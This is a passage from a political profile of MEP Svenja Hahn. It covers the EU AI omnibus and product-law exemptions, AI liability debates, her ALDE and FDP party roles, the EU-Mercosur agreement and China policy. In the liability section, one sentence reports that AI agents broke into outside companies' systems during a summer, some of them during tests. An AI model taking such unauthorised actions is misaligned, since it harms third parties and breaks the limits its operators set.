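Industry complained mainly about paying twice to prove that one product is safe. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology industry association, estimates that the machinery change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. This is very hard to reconcile with the Commission's estimate, when it proposed the AI Act, that a company's costs would be at most €10,000. The Commission has since said that some costs could be higher than it first estimated, but a sixtyfold difference suggests that the two figures measure different things or that at least one is badly wrong.

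The more careful version of the argument, which doesn't depend on a number, is that it matters little which law contains a requirement as long as a manufacturer has to meet it only once. *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), by ZVEI, the German electrical and digital industry association, says that 48 associations wanted a single assessment with the same level of protection, not weaker safety requirements.

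Regulating AI through product laws works only if those laws contain AI-specific requirements. TÜV AI.Lab's *KI in sektoraler Regulierung* (2026) examined 12 of them and found no such requirements in 11. The twelfth, on machinery, covered only some aspects. The study concludes that moving these products out of the AI Act would in practice deregulate high-risk AI. The TÜV companies behind the lab earn money from testing products, so they have an interest in keeping the checks, but anyone can check the count against the laws. The study is the strongest evidence against the full merger that Hahn wanted, and it helps explain why machinery was the easiest case for an exemption.

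Consumer groups and trade unions made similar objections. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the deal removed critical AI systems from the rules and that later delegated acts could weaken protection further, according to Bracy. The trade union federation industriAll Europe warned of "dangerous loopholes" for workers and asked what evidence showed that the existing rules were a disproportionate burden. The question was fair, since the Commission had not assessed the impact of its proposal and the machinery change came later. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) goes further and argues that the Commission should never have proposed the revision, which it says encourages industry lobbying. There is some evidence that lobbyists influenced the text. European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments* reports that one amendment on the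 new dates exactly matched wording that FESI, the sporting goods federation, had sent to MEPs, but it doesn't say who tabled the amendment.

Hahn and Voss (2026) reply to the critics in *Simplifying AI without reducing protection*. They reject the idea that the merger was an attack on consumers or workers, and present it as a response to international competition in which, they argue, layers of regulation weaken Europe. Competition is a reason to remove duplicate rules, but it doesn't show that the product laws would protect people equally well. A better answer would be that the EU can add the missing requirements to each product law, as the final text obliges the Commission to do for machinery. Doing this for about a dozen laws would be a lot of work, and industriAll Europe saw a contradiction in reopening so many laws in the name of simplification.

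Hahn largely agreed with the industry groups that wanted the machinery solution extended to other sectors. She said she had wanted this too, but that it was "not possible with the member states". Bitkom's *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* calls for the same treatment for medical devices and radio equipment. DIGITALEUROPE was particularly disappointed about medical devices because, it says, 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized.

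These sectors may still get some relief. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify which of the AI Act's duties it can limit for products in Section A. It can limit a duty only where the product's own law protects people at least as well. If the TÜV study is right, few duties would qualify today. Hahn therefore won a full exemption for one industry and, for the others, a procedure that may change very little.

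### Liability for harm caused by AI

Product rules are meant to prevent harm, while liability rules determine who pays for it afterwards. Hahn worked on liability early in her first term, when she drafted IMCO's 2020 opinion on a civil liability regime for AI. The opinion was non-binding advice to the Legal Affairs Committee, where Voss was preparing a resolution. In October 2020 the Parliament called for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI pay for damage even if they were not at fault. Because IMCO's advice wasn't binding, the resolution doesn't reliably show what Hahn wanted.

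In 2022 the Commission responded with a more cautious proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Victims would still generally have had to prove fault, but the directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The dispute resumed in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Social Democrats and Greens called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover the development and testing of AI as well as finished products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). This would matter for the summer's incidents because some of them happened during tests. Kokalari replied that the AI Act already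 gave the EU a full set of rules. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive but the member states had been very reluctant (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

Síkela also pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. The AI Act provides for fines, but as Brando Benifei objected, a fine doesn't compensate the victim. The Product Liability Directive is more useful to victims because it covers software and doesn't require proof of fault. A worker injured by the packing robot could use it against the manufacturer, but a person wrongly rejected by hiring software generally could not. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or a missed job. The case for a separate AI law is therefore strongest for the harms the directive leaves out.

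The dispute did not follow party lines exactly. Voss, from the same group as Kokalari, proposed an international inspection system for AI that would include liability requirements. Hahn is not known to have taken a public position. Her dislike of overlapping rules does not reliably indicate that she would side with Kokalari on liability, because Voss shares it.

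## Leading liberal parties in Europe and Germany

Besides her seat in the Parliament, Hahn holds two party offices, neither of which gives her much formal power. As president of the ALDE Party, she works with its member parties, some of which are in government. In Germany, she is one of three deputy leaders of a party that lost all its seats in the national parliament, the Bundestag, in February 2025.

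### What the ALDE Party president can decide

Fourteen liberal parties from eight countries founded the ALDE Party in Stuttgart in March 1976, according to its *Your Freedom Our Fight*. It took its present name in 2012, and most of its funding comes from the EU budget and its members' contributions. It helps its members agree on common positions, coordinates them in European elections and writes a joint manifesto, though German ballot papers list the FDP rather than the ALDE Party.

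ALDE Party's *Articles of Association* (2023) divide its powers among three bodies. The Congress, made up mostly of delegates from the member parties, elects the leadership and approves the manifesto. The Council, also made up of delegates, controls the budget and membership. The Bureau, which consists of the president, the vice-presidents and a treasurer, handles most other business. Its members are unpaid and supposed to serve the whole association, not their national parties. A paid secretary general runs the office day to day.

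The president calls and chairs the Bureau's meetings, where she has one vote, like every other member, and breaks ties. She can also sign for the association or represent it in court on her own. She cannot expel a member party herself, for example for joining a government with the far right. At least seven full members from five countries must request the expulsion, the Bureau can only make a recommendation, and the Council must vote to expel the party by a two-thirds majority. The statutes also don't let her tell member parties or Renew Europe's MEPs how to vote. Most of her influence therefore depends on whether other party leaders listen to her.

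These are the 2023 rules. The party adopted a new version in July 2026, so some details may have changed.

### The 2024 manifesto and the presidency

After leading LYMEC, Hahn became a vice-president of the European Liberal Forum, the ALDE Party's political foundation, in 2020. She became a vice-president of the party in June 2022, according to WEXFO. In that role she worked on Alliance of Her, the party's programme for women in politics, and chaired the committee that drafted the manifesto for the 2024 European election. The committee consulted member parties, citizens and businesses, according to ALDE Party's *Manifestos*, and an extraordinary congress in Brussels adopted the text in March 2024.

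On digital policy, the ALDE Party's *Your Europe, Your Freedom* (2024) calls for a "stable and clear digital rulebook" and for the EU to concentrate on applying the laws it has just passed. New laws should protect privacy and avoid duplicating or contradicting existing ones. The manifesto also proposes digital-by-default public services, faster rural networks and a "European Digital Watchdog" to help counter foreign disinformation. It presents AI mainly as an economic opportunity and supports rules to protect fundamental rights and prevent "authoritarian practices".

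Much of this resembles Hahn's own positions, but a manifesto that dozens of parties have to accept is weak evidence of any one person's views. Its digital chapter mentions neither facial recognition nor encryption, on which she had taken firm positions. Its promise of stability is also in some tension with her later work on the AI omnibus, though she could reply that the manifesto opposed duplication too.

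On 6 October 2024, delegates in Estoril, Portugal, elected Hahn president of the ALDE Party for two years with more than 96% of the vote. Agence Europe's *MEP Svenja Hahn elected ALDE Party President* (2024) gives the same result. The figure excludes abstentions and blank ballots, which don't count under the party's statutes. Neither Agence Europe nor the party's announcement names an opponent, and she probably had none. She succeeded two co-presidents, the Irish senator Timmy Dooley and the Bulgarian MEP Ilhan Kyuchyuk. She is the party's tenth president and the third woman in the post, according to ALDE-PACE's *European liberals elect new leadership at ALDE Congress in Portugal* (2024).

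In her first statement, which ALDE Party published, she said liberals succeed when they "counter populists with progressive reforms". She named the rule of law, economic growth and defence as priorities. Luxembourg's deputy prime minister, Xavier Bettel, told the same congress that liberals were not happy with the result of that June's European election.

The party re-elected her as president in Vienna on 4 July 2026. *Newly elected ALDE Party Bureau ready to get to work* (Devereux, 2026) does not give her share of the vote or name an opponent. At the same congress, she and Beate Meinl-Reisinger, Austria's foreign minister and leader of the liberal party NEOS, presented the Vienna Declaration, a statement of liberal priorities. If the 2023 term limits still apply, Hahn can serve one more term after this one.

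### A deputy leader in the FDP's crisis

Well before she joined the FDP's top leadership, Hahn worked on national policy, including in the 2021 coalition talks. The resulting agreement opposed biometric surveillance, but it isn't known who wrote that passage. Hahn also sat on the party's federal board and chaired its expert committee for international politics.

The government formed after those talks collapsed in late 2024. In the February 2025 election the FDP fell below the 5% it needed to stay in the Bundestag, and Christian Lindner stepped down after more than a decade as leader. At a congress in Berlin that May, delegates chose Christian Dürr to succeed him, with 82% of the vote, according to ALDE Party's *FDP Congress marks new chapter and confirms new leadership*. They elected Hahn as one of three deputies with 76%. Henning Höne, the party's leader in North Rhine-Westphalia, received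 the same share, and Wolfgang Kubicki, a long-serving deputy leader, received 69%, according to FDP's *Neues Team im Kampf für die Freiheit* (2025).

Hahn attributed the defeat to the party's lack of a vision of its own. She said it had been absorbed in day-to-day politics and had failed to show people what the country could look like with the FDP's help. In the FDP's *Das neue Team will mit Inhalten überzeugen* (2025), she says it troubled her that young people no longer trusted the party with the future. She had been on the federal board, so this was partly criticism of a leadership she belonged to.

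Hahn wanted to renew the party's organisation, personnel and ideas. She wanted members to stop sorting each other into left and right camps and to take a more active part. She proposed a "promise of freedom" to voters, under which the state would not watch its citizens and would give them the education and strong economy they need to make something of their lives. She considers social and economic liberalism inseparable.

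Hahn explains what the FDP should stand for more clearly than what it should do. Franziska Brandmann, who then led the Young Liberals, was more specific about what had gone wrong. She said the campaign had talked too much about the economy and too little about a modern, working state, and that the party had to reach more women. Hahn's wish to join the two kinds of liberalism is in line with this criticism, but the party's reports of her speech and interview contain no detailed plan for changing its organisation.

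The new team didn't stop the decline. In 2026 the FDP won 4.4% in Baden-Württemberg and 2.1% in Rhineland-Palatinate, too little for seats in either state parliament, and the entire leadership resigned. On 30 May, Kubicki, then 74, beat Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann for the leadership by 390 votes to 259, according to DPA's *Germany's ailing Free Democrats pick 74-year-old Kubicki as new leader* (2026).

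Delegates re-elected Hahn with 72%, slightly less than the year before but the best result of the three deputies. Höne received 71% and Linda Teuteberg 66%, as osna.fm's *Martin Hagen Elected FDP General Secretary with Subpar Vote Share* reports. All three of Dürr's deputies were back in the leadership, one of them as leader.

Hahn is not known to have endorsed either candidate. She had ties to both: she had served as deputy leader alongside Kubicki, and Strack-Zimmermann leads the FDP's members in the European Parliament. *FDP elects new leader at party Congress* (Devereux, 2026), written for the ALDE Party, describes the contest but does not mention Hahn taking a position. The new leadership's mandate runs only until the next regular congress in 2027. North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, also votes that spring.

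### The Mercosur agreement

Hahn's work in the Parliament and her two party offices overlap most in trade. The EU negotiated for about 25 years with Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, members of the South American bloc Mercosur, to lower tariffs and open markets. Hahn was Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur in INTA on the resulting agreement.

The deal comes in two parts. An interim agreement covers trade, which is the EU's responsibility, so it needs the consent of the Council and the European Parliament but not of national parliaments. The broader partnership agreement also covers political cooperation and needs national ratification as well. The FDP's group in the Bundestag had already accepted such a split as a second-best option in its *Chancen in Südamerika nutzen* (2024), because it would be faster.

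Hahn argues that the German economy in particular would benefit from the EU-Mercosur agreement, according to a summary in Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper. In a statement quoted by Beaudouin (2025) in *EU-Mercosur Partnership Agreement*, she says that removing Mercosur's high tariffs would save EU exporters more than €4 billion a year. ALDE Party (2026) lists cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, all important industries in Germany, among those that would gain. Hahn also argues that the agreement would help security, because companies that can sell to South America and buy raw materials such as lithium there depend less on China and the United States.

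German companies seem to expect more modest gains. In a 2025 survey by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, about a third of some 2,600 firms active abroad expected the deal to help their business, about two thirds expected no effect, and 2% expected harm. These results support her claim that German business would gain overall.

European farmers object that they would face unfair competition. The EU first responded with a safeguard law, which the Parliament adopted in February 2026 by 483 votes to 102, with 67 abstentions. European Parliament's *Mercosur* explains that the EU could temporarily withdraw the lower tariff if, for example, a surge in beef imports harmed European producers. Benoît Cassart, a Belgian member of Hahn's group, thought this was not enough. In Newswav's *MEPs and EU states headed for clash over farmer safeguards*, he also calls for "mirror clauses", which would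 require imports to meet the production standards that European farmers follow. The safeguard would not help farmers if imports stayed steady but were cheap because producers abroad followed looser rules.

Other opponents had legal objections. Greens argued that a "rebalancing mechanism" would let Mercosur countries challenge EU laws that hurt their trade. Critics also questioned whether the EU could split the deal. On 21 January 2026, four days after the signing, the Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the deal was compatible with the EU treaties (European Parliament, *EU-Mercosur*, 2026). Among German MEPs, 54 voted against the referral and 35 voted for it. Those in favour were mainly Greens, members of Die Linke and members of the far-right AfD (Kozaczyńska, *Delay of EU-Mercosur deal sparks discontent in Berlin*, 2026).

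Hahn called the delay "a self-inflicted blow to the EU". She replied to the objections by saying that trade policy belongs to the EU, that the Parliament and the Council ratify trade agreements democratically, and that "no standards will be lowered" (quoted by Beaudouin, 2026, in *Renew Europe welcomes the determination of Mercosur partners*). The first two points are a good answer to the charge that the deal bypasses member states, since their governments vote in the Council. The third is less convincing because the EU can keep its own food standards and still import goods produced under weaker ones, which was Cassart's complaint. The rebalancing mechanism doesn't repeal EU laws, but the prospect of compensating trading partners could discourage lawmakers from passing new ones.

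In the same statement, she urged the Commission to consider applying the agreement provisionally, before the Parliament had consented. Her group had ruled that out only five days earlier (Beaudouin, 2026, *Renew Europe welcomes the signing of the EU-Mercosur partnership agreement*). Her position is hard to reconcile with her point about democratic ratification, because she relied on the Parliament's vote to make the deal legitimate while urging the Commission to consider not waiting for it. In her defence, the referral had changed the situation, since the Court could take up to two years and she thought European companies couldn't wait that long.

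The Commission did what she wanted, and the trade part of the EU–Mercosur agreement has applied provisionally since 1 May 2026. According to In Principle's *EU–Mercosur agreement, continued*, the deal can't fully enter into force without changes if the Court finds it incompatible with the treaties. The Bundestag approved the partnership agreement on 13 November 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Ja zum Partnerschaftsabkommen der EU mit den Mercosur-Staaten*). The FDP had campaigned for the deal for years but no longer had any seats in the Bundestag.

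### China and human rights

Hahn wants trade policy to take account of human rights, and she belongs to IPAC, the network of legislators concerned with China. The manifesto she oversaw calls for sanctions on Chinese officials responsible for abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong. It would let the EU revisit its stalled investment agreement with China only if Beijing first lifted its sanctions on European politicians and scholars and the agreement brought real commitments on human rights, among other things. She seems to differ from the FDP's former Bundestag group on linking trade to other goals. In a 2024 paper, the group wanted future trade agreements to cover only trade, without sustainability goals or extra chapters on matters such as labour.
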